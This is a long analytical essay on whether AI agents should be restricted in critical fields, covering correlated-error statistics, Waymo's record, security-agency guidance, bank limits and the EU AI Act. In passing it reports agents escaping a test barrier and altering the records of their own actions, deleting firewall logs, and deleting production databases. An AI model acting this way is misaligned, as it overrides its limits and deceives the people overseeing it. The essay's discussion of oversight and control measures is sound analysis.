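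This supports premise 2, that people cannot foresee which systems an agent will damage, better than most of the cases from ordinary use do. When an agent has an open internet connection, listing its privileges helps little, because the list includes every poorly protected system in the world. Closing the connection shortens the list, and Irregular has since done this for all the models it tests, according to Semafor. This works only as long as the barrier holds, and OpenAI's barrier failed.

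## Does unpredictability justify keeping agents out of critical fields?

Hospitals and power stations already depend on staff, suppliers and ageing machinery that nobody can fully predict, so unpredictability alone is a weak reason to keep agents out. Supporters of restriction have to show that unpredictable agents are worse than these existing hazards. They can argue that agents may cause irreversible damage, that copies of one model can all fail at the same time, and that whoever deploys an agent has a duty to prove it safe.

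### Damage that nobody can undo

Organisations usually learn to use a new tool by making mistakes with it and correcting them. This doesn't work when a mistake can't be undone, such as giving a patient a fatal dose of a drug.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, gives a military example. In 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff compared separate warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The episode is a good reason to have people check warnings before a launch, but a weaker reason to keep computers out of early warning, because staff used other warning systems to find the error.

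Mitchell and colleagues reject only the top level of their five-level scale of agents, where the model writes new code and runs it. At the bottom level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At all four of these lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders.

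Mitchell and colleagues based their argument on a review of products, research and news coverage, which can suggest that risk rises with autonomy but not by how much. It is also unclear which agents count as fully autonomous. Coding agents routinely write and run code, which puts them at the top of the paper's autonomy scale. But Mitchell and colleagues also define a fully autonomous agent as one whose code can go beyond predefined constraints, so an agent in a secure sandbox might not count.

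Pope Leo XIV's argument for human control applies regardless of AI error rates. In a speech to AI researchers on 30 October 2026, he said that people must never delegate certain decisions (Leo XIV, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He said that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", in the English wording quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026).

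The Pope said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. But the rule about delegation is meant to keep a human responsible, so it would apply even to a perfectly predictable machine. The rule also allows AI in a hospital or a court, as long as an informed person really controls the decision. The only AI systems the Pope urged governments to move towards banning were lethal autonomous weapons.

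### Copies that fail together

Because a thousand copies of an agent all run on the same model, an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead many, and a faulty update can reach all of them at once. Mistakes are less likely to be shared among a hospital's 1,000 nurses, who differ in training, habits and how rested they are.

Average error rates hide this danger. If each of n decisions goes wrong with probability p, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the total number of errors is

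np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of one in 1,000, the average number of errors is ten, regardless of how correlated the errors are. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is about 3 if the errors are independent and about 32 if the correlation between them is only 0.01. Even a slight tendency for errors to occur together makes large clusters of errors much more likely, and a test that reports only the average would not show this.

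Copies of an agent share the systematic errors that come from the model, but their random errors differ from run to run. An erratic agent is harder to predict in any single run, but its copies are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day. A very consistent agent is more dangerous than an erratic one if it is consistently wrong. Copies can also influence one another, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

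A flaw in the software that driverless taxis share can affect a whole fleet, unlike one person's bad driving, but a correction can reach the whole fleet too. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. It stopped the service before any of its cars had a crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix.

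In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the danger of shared weaknesses to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The two Princeton researchers, who also measured agents' reliability with Rabanser, argue against rules that limit who may build powerful models, since such rules would leave more organisations dependent on fewer models. A restriction on use does not have this drawback. A grid operator could also reduce the risk by using models from several companies, although these might still share some weaknesses.

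### Who has to prove what

A hospital chooses to deploy an agent, benefits from it and holds the only full records of its runs, while patients suffer much of the harm if the agent fails. These are good reasons to make the hospital show that the agent is safe enough, rather than make patients show that it is dangerous. Regulators already take this approach to aircraft and medical devices.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a useful example, although they oppose broad precautionary limits. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was using the treatment to predict the disease. An independent assessment before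 deployment might have caught this.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that those who propose restrictions should bear the burden of justifying them. A precautionary rule limits people's freedom because of harm that has not happened and may never happen. The paper argues that such a rule therefore needs a stronger justification than a rule against demonstrated harm, especially if a less restrictive measure would work. It also objects to rules that burden companies for harm that other people cause.

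That essay is mostly about criminals misusing AI and about limits on which models companies may release. The second objection is much weaker against a rule for hospitals or banks, because an organisation that lets an agent act in its name is directly responsible for the result. The first objection still applies, because some agents do harmless work in critical fields, and a government that bans all of them has to explain why a narrower rule would not be enough.

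In his speech, Pope Leo XIV left the details of proof to institutions. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*, he called for shared standards and independent oversight so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain remedies for harm.

### People are unpredictable too

Nobody can predict exactly what a surgeon or a bond trader will do next. Mood, hunger and lack of sleep affect human decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues list freedom from these influences as a possible benefit of agents. Society still lets surgeons operate, after training and under supervision. On this view, agents should be compared with the fallible people who would otherwise do the work.

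Supporters of restriction can reply that institutions have had centuries to learn how people fail, and that a surgeon can lose a licence or face a court, which an agent cannot. They can add that a tired nurse makes mistakes with one patient at a time, while an agent used across many hospitals could make the same mistake with many patients at once. How much this last difference matters depends on how often nurses and agents make mistakes and how many patients are affected.

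Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day. Its staff get one in 100 wrong, independently of one another, which means about 100 errors a day. An agent gets only one in 1,000 wrong, or about ten a day. Now and then, however, the agent's developer issues a faulty update that spoils all 10,000 of a day's decisions before anyone reverses it. If this happens on a fraction q of days, the agent's average number of errors per day is

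10(1 − q) + 10,000q = 10 + 9,990q

This equals the staff's 100 errors when q is about 0.009, or one faulty update every 111 days. If they are rarer than that, the agent makes fewer errors overall. The yearly averages are:

| Faulty updates | Agent's errors per year | Staff's errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 4,649 | 36,500 |
| One a year | 13,640 | 36,500 |
| Four a year | 43,610 | 36,500 |
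| Twelve a year | 123,530 | 36,500 |

How quickly the organisation notices a faulty update matters as much as how often one occurs. If it took a week, the agent would be the better choice only if faulty updates were more than about 777 days apart. If the organisation worked around the clock and noticed within an hour, the agent would still be the better choice with a faulty update every five days.

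By these totals, 10,000 errors on one day are no worse than 100 errors on each of 100 days. For wrong invoices, the single bad day may even be better, because a program can reissue the whole batch, while staff would have to find scattered errors one by one.

Suppose instead that the errors are wrong prescriptions, and that the local hospitals can treat up to 300 affected patients a day in time to prevent lasting harm. The staff's daily total rarely differs from 100 by more than 20 or 30, so the hospitals can cope. After a faulty update to the agent, 9,700 patients go without timely treatment. If faulty updates ever happen, however rarely, the staff cause less lasting harm than the agent.

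The result changes again if none of the errors can be reversed. With one faulty update a year, the staff would cause 36,500 permanent harms and the agent 13,640. Irreversibility alone therefore isn't a reason to prefer people. It becomes one when an organisation can repair a few errors but not thousands at once, or when one disaster is worse than a larger number of scattered harms, perhaps because the disaster destroys trust in the whole service.

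Nobody knows q when an agent is new. If the risk is the same each day and independent of other days, it takes about 330 days without a faulty update to show with 95% confidence that such updates happen less than once every 111 days on average. Showing that they happen less than once every ten years would take about 30 years without one, and changing the model or the update procedure could mean starting the count again.

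The example understates the risk of staff errors, because a misleading memo or a fault in shared software can make people err together too. It also overstates the risk from the agent, which the organisation could reduce by trying each update on 5% of its decisions for a day. An obvious fault would then spoil only 500 decisions, and the agent would make fewer errors than the staff unless faulty updates arrived more than once every five or six days. A one-day trial would miss a fault that takes weeks to appear, such as an agent gradually becoming too generous with refunds.

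### Evidence in place of foresight

People don't need to predict each of an agent's actions if they have enough evidence of how often those actions end badly. Waymo's self-driving cars have the best-known record of this kind. The cars have far fewer possible actions than an agent working on a computer, but no passenger could predict every movement of the wheel.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. The cars were in 95% fewer crashes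 causing serious injury or death, a difference of 55, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

IIHS, the US motor insurers' research institute, independently reached similar results with older data, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Robotaxi companies must report any physical contact, while people often don't report a scratched bumper. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers therefore counted only crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, including any in which an airbag opened. This left 64 driverless crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

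Waymo's own comparison depends on its estimate of crashes by human drivers, which raises the figure for injury crashes by 32% to account for unreported ones. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 76%, still a large difference. The comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities where it almost never snows. Some critics say the results mainly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking, because Waymo's expensively equipped cars are compared with an average fleet that includes old ones, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. The IIHS president, David Harkey, considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion.

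Even with these reservations, the evidence for Waymo is much better than any for office agents, partly because driving is easy to study statistically. Miles of city driving are much alike, crashes are easy to recognise, and companies have to report them. Police records also allow a comparison with human drivers in the same areas.

An office agent might both reconcile accounts and redraft contracts, and a bank could infer little about the second task from 10,000 successes at the first. The agent's errors may go unnoticed for weeks, often nobody has to report them, and the bank may never have measured how often its own staff get the same task wrong. A record of a million routine refunds would be more comparable to Waymo's record of miles driven. Statistical evidence can therefore justify using an agent for one narrow, repetitive job much sooner than it can justify using a general assistant.

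Supporters of restriction have two good replies. First, the worst outcomes are also the rarest. After 271 million miles, Waymo still cannot calculate a separate rate for fatal crashes, and power grids will not have millions of comparable emergencies to study. Second, somebody has to bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Organisations can reduce that risk by starting under supervision, as robotaxi companies did. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS considered reportable, 25 happened while a person was supervising the car. A grid agent could spend its first years proposing actions for engineers to accept or reject.

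### Limiting the harm

An organisation can also accept that an agent is unpredictable and limit what it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend borrowing methods from older branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when some measure passes a set limit. Regulators introduced circuit breakers on stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, although they could not predict what each trading program would do. Narayanan and Kapoor also want designers to make an agent's actions reversible where possible.

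These methods weaken premise 2, but only if the limits actually hold. PocketOS did not know what its token could do, and OpenAI's agents got past the barrier around their test. Some jobs also require the dangerous action. An agent that dispenses medicine has to be able to dispense it. A maximum dose would prevent many disasters, but it would not stop the agent from giving a patient the wrong drug. Where no limit removes the danger and nobody can reverse the action, least privilege, like a restriction, would leave the final step to a person.

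Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can foresee all of AI's effects, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion from those who want prohibitions. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". They argue that regulators who cannot foresee the harms cannot choose the right things to ban. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and better defences for hospitals and power grids.

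Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. But they support rules for particular sectors and say that governments must regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. They object to restricting a whole field because the tasks within it vary too much. An insurer may use AI to decide claims or just to read scanned forms, and those two tasks may differ more in risk than insurance does from another industry. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

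Resilience has weaknesses too. It helps most with damage that people can repair, and somebody has to pay for it in advance. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call governments' efforts so far underwhelming and name hospitals and power grids among the systems that lack adequate defences. A supporter of restriction could accept their whole argument and still want agents kept out of those systems until they have adequate defences.

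They also expected organisations to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work, because a system would first have to perform well on less important tasks. The major US banks' use of agents makes such caution harder to assume, but it does not refute the prediction, because the banks limit what the agents can access.

### Requirements that rise with autonomy

Rabanser, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues take a position between prohibition and free use. They say that the less people supervise an agent, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work. It would be unacceptable working alone, because nobody would stop its failures from taking effect. They think this explains how coding assistants became so popular despite making mistakes.

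An organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work. Rabanser and colleagues compare this to aircraft certification. They also warn that developers could train an agent to score well without fixing its underlying faults, and that an agent can be perfectly consistent in pursuing the wrong goal, so they would treat a good score as necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

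The proposal avoids a blanket rule for each field, but it depends on people checking the agent's work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a person who has to approve every action will often approve actions without properly checking them. The requirements should probably also rise with the possible harm, not just with the agent's autonomy, because an unsupervised agent that books meeting rooms needs less scrutiny than a supervised one that can shut down a substation.

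A threshold set by one organisation would not prevent a cascade between organisations. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on Bruce Schneier's website, points out that people soon stop trusting an agent that books them the wrong flights. But they can't learn this way from a cascade in which every agent did what its owner wanted. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for protection against their own agents and against attackers, but little reason to pay for the stability of everyone else's systems. The article therefore calls preventing systemic risk "the job of governments".

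The article recommends joint tests of different companies' models, research into possible cascades, and perhaps a universal identification system for agents. None of these measures would keep agents out of a field, and keeping them out would only partly solve the problem. In the disaster the article imagines, the trouble began with agents at internet companies, which a ban at power utilities would not have covered.

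### Where the sides part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that organisations could measure. Opponents of broad restriction expect shared failures to be rare, or at least quickly stopped, and expect limits on an agent's access to hold. Supporters doubt both, and there is too little public data to show who is right. Better records of faulty updates, detection times and breached limits would bring the two sides closer, at least on routine tasks.

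They also disagree about what to do until those records exist. One side would keep agents away from a dangerous task until someone has shown that they do it safely, and the other would allow them unless someone can show a serious risk that no milder rule would control. The first approach is easier to defend for irreversible actions, because people can end a mistaken delay later but may be unable to correct a mistaken approval. But delay also leads to deaths if the agent would have made fewer fatal errors than the staff.

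Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. People who agree on every number in the example of 10,000 decisions can still disagree about whether one disaster is worse than a larger number of scattered harms. Anyone who shares the Pope's view of responsibility will want a person to control decisions about life, freedom and force even if an agent makes fewer mistakes.

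## What limits have security agencies and organisations set?

Most of the limits that security agencies and companies had set by late 2026 are narrower than the argument for restriction requires. They keep agents away from particular tasks, systems or accounts but let them work elsewhere in the same hospital or bank.

### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the broadest advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in May 2026, before most of that year's testing incidents. It is intended for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and other companies. It groups the dangers of agents into privilege, design, behaviour, structural and accountability risks.

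In their example of a privilege risk, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when the agent starts work. A criminal breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's powers, including changing contracts and approving payments. No alarm sounds, because the records show a trusted agent doing what it has permission to do.

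Design risks come from how an organisation builds a system. For example, a company might add another firm's scheduling tool to its customer-support agent without reviewing the tool's access. The agent checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored results, so an intruder who takes over the tool can use account functions that should need a fresh check every time. If the company has not separated its systems properly, the intruder can also reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

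Behaviour risks include specification gaming, deception and abilities that the designers never planned. The agencies class the patching agent that deleted firewall logs as a behaviour risk, although its excessive permissions mattered at least as much as its behaviour. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools, for example when several agents repeatedly plan the same work until their computers fail. An accountability risk arises when a group of agents approves a wrong payment. Each agent handled a small part and the records are fragmented, so nobody can work out which decision caused the error or who is responsible.

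Unpredictability is only one of the agencies' reasons for these limits. In the purchasing and customer-support examples, an attacker and careless permissions cause the damage, and a perfectly predictable agent would be just as easy to exploit. Better models would therefore remove only some of the reasons for the limits.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards and testing methods mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs to exist, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

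This advice comes close to assuming premise 1, that people cannot foresee an agent's next action. But it restricts the tasks agents may do, whereas the argument's conclusion restricts the fields they may work in. A hospital could follow the advice and still use an agent to order stationery. An online clothes shop is not in a critical field, but to follow the advice it would have to keep its agent away from customers' card details.

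The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave the boundary between low and high risk vague. They recommend that each organisation classify its agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, so a company eager to save money can understate the risks. Organisations may already have gone beyond the advice. The agencies' introduction describes agents supporting "mission-critical capabilities" across critical infrastructure and defence.

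The document's advice is not law and carries no penalties, so a power company that gives an agent wide access against it does not break the law merely by doing so. The disclaimer describes the material as general and excludes liability for any loss from relying on it.

### The main measures

The agencies treat least privilege as critical. They want it to limit what an agent can do and when, as well as which systems it can reach, and they advise organisations to replace permanent passwords with ones that expire when the job is finished. They also say that a central system should check every request as it arrives, and that no agent should be able to change its own privileges. These rules would have helped PocketOS, the car-rental software company whose agent deleted its production database. The token the agent found would have worked only for web addresses and expired once that job was over.

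The agencies also say that an agent should begin with little independence and gain more as evaluations go well. If it does something unexpected, the system should cut its permissions automatically. The agencies set no threshold for moving to the next stage, and some thresholds would take too long to test. An agent that processes 100 invoices a day needs 30 days without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 invoices. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need about 82 years. Gradual autonomy can therefore reveal common errors while keeping the harm tolerable, but it cannot show that an agent is fit for work where one rare error would be a disaster.

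The agencies warn that existing security evaluations are sensitive to small changes of wording and only partly resemble real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation that follows their advice on this measure therefore has to decide when to trust an agent using tests that the agencies consider unreliable.

They want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could misjudge its own action as harmless. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review, and agents should work where they cannot write to the logs. Either rule would have saved the firewall logs in the patching example, though the first would have worked only if the reviewer read the request properly.

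For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept approval by several agents. Suppose three agents review each action and each misses one bad action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they run on the same model and share its blind spots, they may all miss nearly one in ten. High-stakes actions need a person's approval as well as the agents'.

The last main measure is reversibility. People should be able to undo an agent's work and to return the agent itself to an earlier version that behaved well. Restoring an earlier version does not bring back files that the newer one deleted. Recovering those files requires a backup the agent cannot reach, but PocketOS had kept its backups on the same storage volume as its database. When an agent is uncertain, the agencies want it to stop and refer the matter to a person.

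They also recommend combining written "do-not-do" rules with hard constraints that the agent cannot override. Replit's agent, which deleted a database during a code freeze, had only written rules.

### Industrial control systems

Stopping is not always safe in a power station or a waterworks, where computers called operational technology control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. For AI in such systems, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to the *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US agency CISA and partner agencies published in December 2025.

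The four principles are that operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether it suits their intended use, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. The principles are advice, like the later guidance, and cover AI in general as well as agents.

Some safeguards meant for office computers may be less effective for physical equipment. For example, backups that restore deleted files cannot repair a burst pipe. If a faulty agent was balancing an electricity supply, shutting it down is not enough, because something else must take over at once. An operator can avoid much of this risk by having the agent only recommend settings, either to an engineer or to a conventional controller that rejects values outside a fixed range.

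### Customers' agents in bank accounts

Banks have gone further than this advice with third-party agents. In October 2026 several large US banks said they did not let these agents log in to customer accounts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* identifies the apparent trigger as the launch of Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which can fill in forms, negotiate and make purchases for its user.

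A bank's computers cannot distinguish an agent that logs in with a customer's password from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate record of what it did. It also defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra check meant to confirm that the right person is logging in. This violates least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, because a customer who only wants advice about spending has to give the agent enough access to empty the account.

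The banks' responses differed. JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told analysts on 13 October that the bank would not let in just any outside agent, because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that a spokeswoman confirmed the bank already barred third parties from logging in with customers' credentials. Customers can still share balances and similar data through open banking, in which an approved provider retrieves the data over a controlled connection. An agent using this data can read it but cannot pay a bill.

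The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks unauthorised agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Wurster receives a daily count and thinks it is low because few people use agents for their finances yet (Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026)). Schwab is also building its own connection for outside agents, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI applications to other software. The protocol alone does not make a connection read-only, so Schwab will have to set permissions that let an agent see balances and do research but not move money.

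Morgan Stanley began blocking all third-party agents from its platforms. A spokesperson said that the bank had not observed any rogue agents there, so the block was a precaution. The American Bazaar reported that, before the block, the bank had begun giving agents access for a limited group of its workplace business's corporate clients and planned to extend this to about 3,400 companies whose employee share plans it administers. It is unclear whether the October decision changed that plan.

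### What the agents had done

*Scoop* (Madison Mills, 2026), an article published on the news site Axios on 22 October, cites unnamed sources who said that major banks had detected unauthorised agents in customer accounts, and that some of these agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Bank executives called the situation horrifying.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Mills told CBS that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts, and were largely doing what their users had asked. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case of a customer losing money through the reported activity.

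"Unauthorised" also has two meanings here. The bank has not authorised the agent, because its terms require customers to log in themselves, but the customer usually has. According to Gulf News, a person in the banking industry told Reuters that such activity does not automatically count as unauthorised if the customer chose to share the password. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accepted that such logins may break a bank's terms but denied that they were cyberattacks. He wanted banks to support agents that customers have authorised, perhaps with read-only access, and to be careful about anything more.

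It is hard to tell from these cases whether agents exceeded their instructions. A bank can see that an agent phoned its call centre, but not what the customer told the agent to do. Sources also told Mills that many banks are broadly unable to tell whether a customer is directing an agent's activity. The reports are therefore weak evidence for premise 1. They are better evidence that banks cannot supervise agents that use a customer's identity, which would be a problem even if the agents always followed instructions.

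JPMorgan, Schwab and Citigroup had all made their positions public by 16 October, six days before the Axios article. Mills's sources say that worries about agents prompted the restrictions, but the public account of agents acting by themselves came afterwards.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. An agent could move a customer's spare cash every night to wherever it earns most. On $10,000, the customer would receive $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained* reports that JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, described personal agents as largely an extension of the competition banks already face for deposits and from financial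 technology firms. Barnum also called password sharing insecure. The security argument is sound whatever the banks' motives, but it justifies a ban on shared passwords better than a permanent ban on agents that move money, because a bank could give an approved agent its own identity and a spending limit.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Wells Fargo lets customers use AI agents at their own risk, under terms that took effect on 24 November. The bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, even if the agent went beyond the customer's instructions. It accepts no duty to monitor agents, but may cut off their access at any time.

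Wells Fargo customers who want to stop an agent must withdraw its authority, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks. They remain liable until they have told the bank, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. Wells Fargo set these rules because customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but carried on.

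Citigroup bars AI agents from logging in and holds customers responsible for what outside agents do if they let them in anyway, even if the agent leaks the customer's password or is hacked. Citi's own AI tools are exempt, so using them adds no liability, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. PNC and Citizens have adopted similar positions. JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

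These clauses do not forbid the use of agents, but they may discourage people who read them from using one. They also make customers bear losses from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, which customers can do little to reduce. A customer knows what the agent was supposed to do but cannot inspect the model. The developer, who can change the model, is not a party to the agreement between bank and customer. The bank has the transaction records, but it has less reason to look for an agent's errors when it has to pay less for them. How far such clauses can be enforced depends on consumer law.

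Some developers have limited what their own products can do. TechRadar notes that Google's Gemini now has a read-only feature for analysing spending, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November. Meta offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for problems such as loss, damage and price drops. The cover seems designed for shopping, and would repay little of the loss if an agent sent a house deposit to the wrong account.

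### The banks' own agents

Banks have more control over agents they run themselves, and they have set more detailed limits on them. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) described how several large and mid-sized banks reacted to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test. All the banking sources are anonymous, and some of the measures have only one source.

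Four sources said that banks were separating their agents from critical systems and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity. Two said that banks were keeping test environments apart from the systems they use for daily business. One said that banks now limit how long an agent can keep working and block its access to passwords and records. One source also described a cap on how much work an agent may do, which Hindustan Times included in its longer version of the story.

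Several of these limits match known failures. PocketOS's agent found a password in an unrelated file, and OpenAI's agents altered the records of their own actions. A time limit would have interrupted Anthropic's test runs, which went on for 10 hours or more before they did harm or ended. But a time limit achieves little if the agent just starts again. If each step has a 99% chance of going as expected, 100 steps have a 37% chance of all doing so, whether the agent takes them in one run or in ten runs of ten. A time limit helps more if a person checks the work between runs or the system discards a faulty plan.

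One source told Reuters that banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. The banks need to record which systems an agent entered, what it did there and whether a person approved it. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that rules designed for people do not always work for agents. For example, if an agent starts using a human employee's credentials, a log that identifies users by their credentials would show the employee instead of the agent, so the banks are studying how to detect this.

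Banks are also reviewing kill switches, which disconnect a faulty agent from other systems, according to four sources. The switch has to find any processes the agent has created, since these might keep running after the agent is disconnected. The sources did not describe the switches as a finished safeguard.

Disconnecting an agent can interrupt a bank's business. One source said banks were therefore testing backup procedures for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. A bank would be unlikely to need these backups if its agents did only minor jobs, so some banks have probably given agents more important work than the five countries' agencies recommend.

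The banks still use agents. Dimon said that JPMorgan already uses them internally and will expand their use. Morgan Stanley says it will keep its agents under human oversight at all times and give them no autonomy over portfolio decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. However, one of Reuters' sources said the Hugging Face attack had made banks more hesitant to adopt the newest models.

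Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US bank regulator, says that banks now put much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal. The security agencies recommend making the same assumption, and the banks have reached a similar conclusion, that they should keep using agents but reduce what each one can access.

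### Who restricts what

Companies outside banking have also shut out customers' agents. Amazon's conditions of use forbid unauthorised agents, and the company has put technical blocks on Muse and sent demands to Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can act for its user. The airline Delta and the review site Yelp have excluded agents too, according to National Law Review. A bad purchase on a shopping site does little harm and can usually be reversed, so these blocks have more to do with companies wanting to control who uses their sites than with the dangers of critical fields.

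| Who sets the limit | What it covers | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber agencies of five countries | Agents in any organisation | Advice: low-risk tasks only, no broad access |
| CISA and partner agencies | AI in industrial control systems | Advice: human oversight and fail-safes |
| Morgan Stanley | Third-party agents on its platforms | Block |
| JPMorgan and Citigroup | Third-party agents in customer accounts | Block on logins; read-only data through approved providers |
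| Charles Schwab | Third-party agents in customer accounts | Block on unauthorised agents; read-only connection in development |
| Wells Fargo | Third-party agents in customer accounts | No block; the customer bears the risk |
| Several large and mid-sized US banks | Their own agents | Limits on access, running time and workload; kill switches under review |
| Amazon | Third-party agents on its shopping site | Block on unauthorised agents |

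## Which laws restrict AI in critical fields, and what new ones are proposed?

Almost no law in force bans AI agents from an entire critical field. Legislators have mostly set conditions on particular uses. The most detailed conditions, in the European Union's AI Act, do not apply until December 2027. Most of the proposals that followed the 2026 testing incidents concern how companies develop powerful models, and would do little to change which agents a hospital or power company may use.

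### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act classes two kinds of AI system as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. The second is AI with a listed use in one of eight areas. These include critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

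The list covers critical fields unevenly. In banking, it includes AI that judges whether a person is creditworthy, but not an agent that moves money between accounts. In health care, it includes AI that ranks emergency patients by urgency. In energy and water, it includes only AI used as a safety component. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

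A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make it keep logs and ensure that it is suitably accurate and robust. The company must also design it for human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that people must be able to supervise how the system functions and ensure that it is used as intended. The recital, or explanatory passage, behind this duty is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya and calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and for overseers with the training and authority to intervene.

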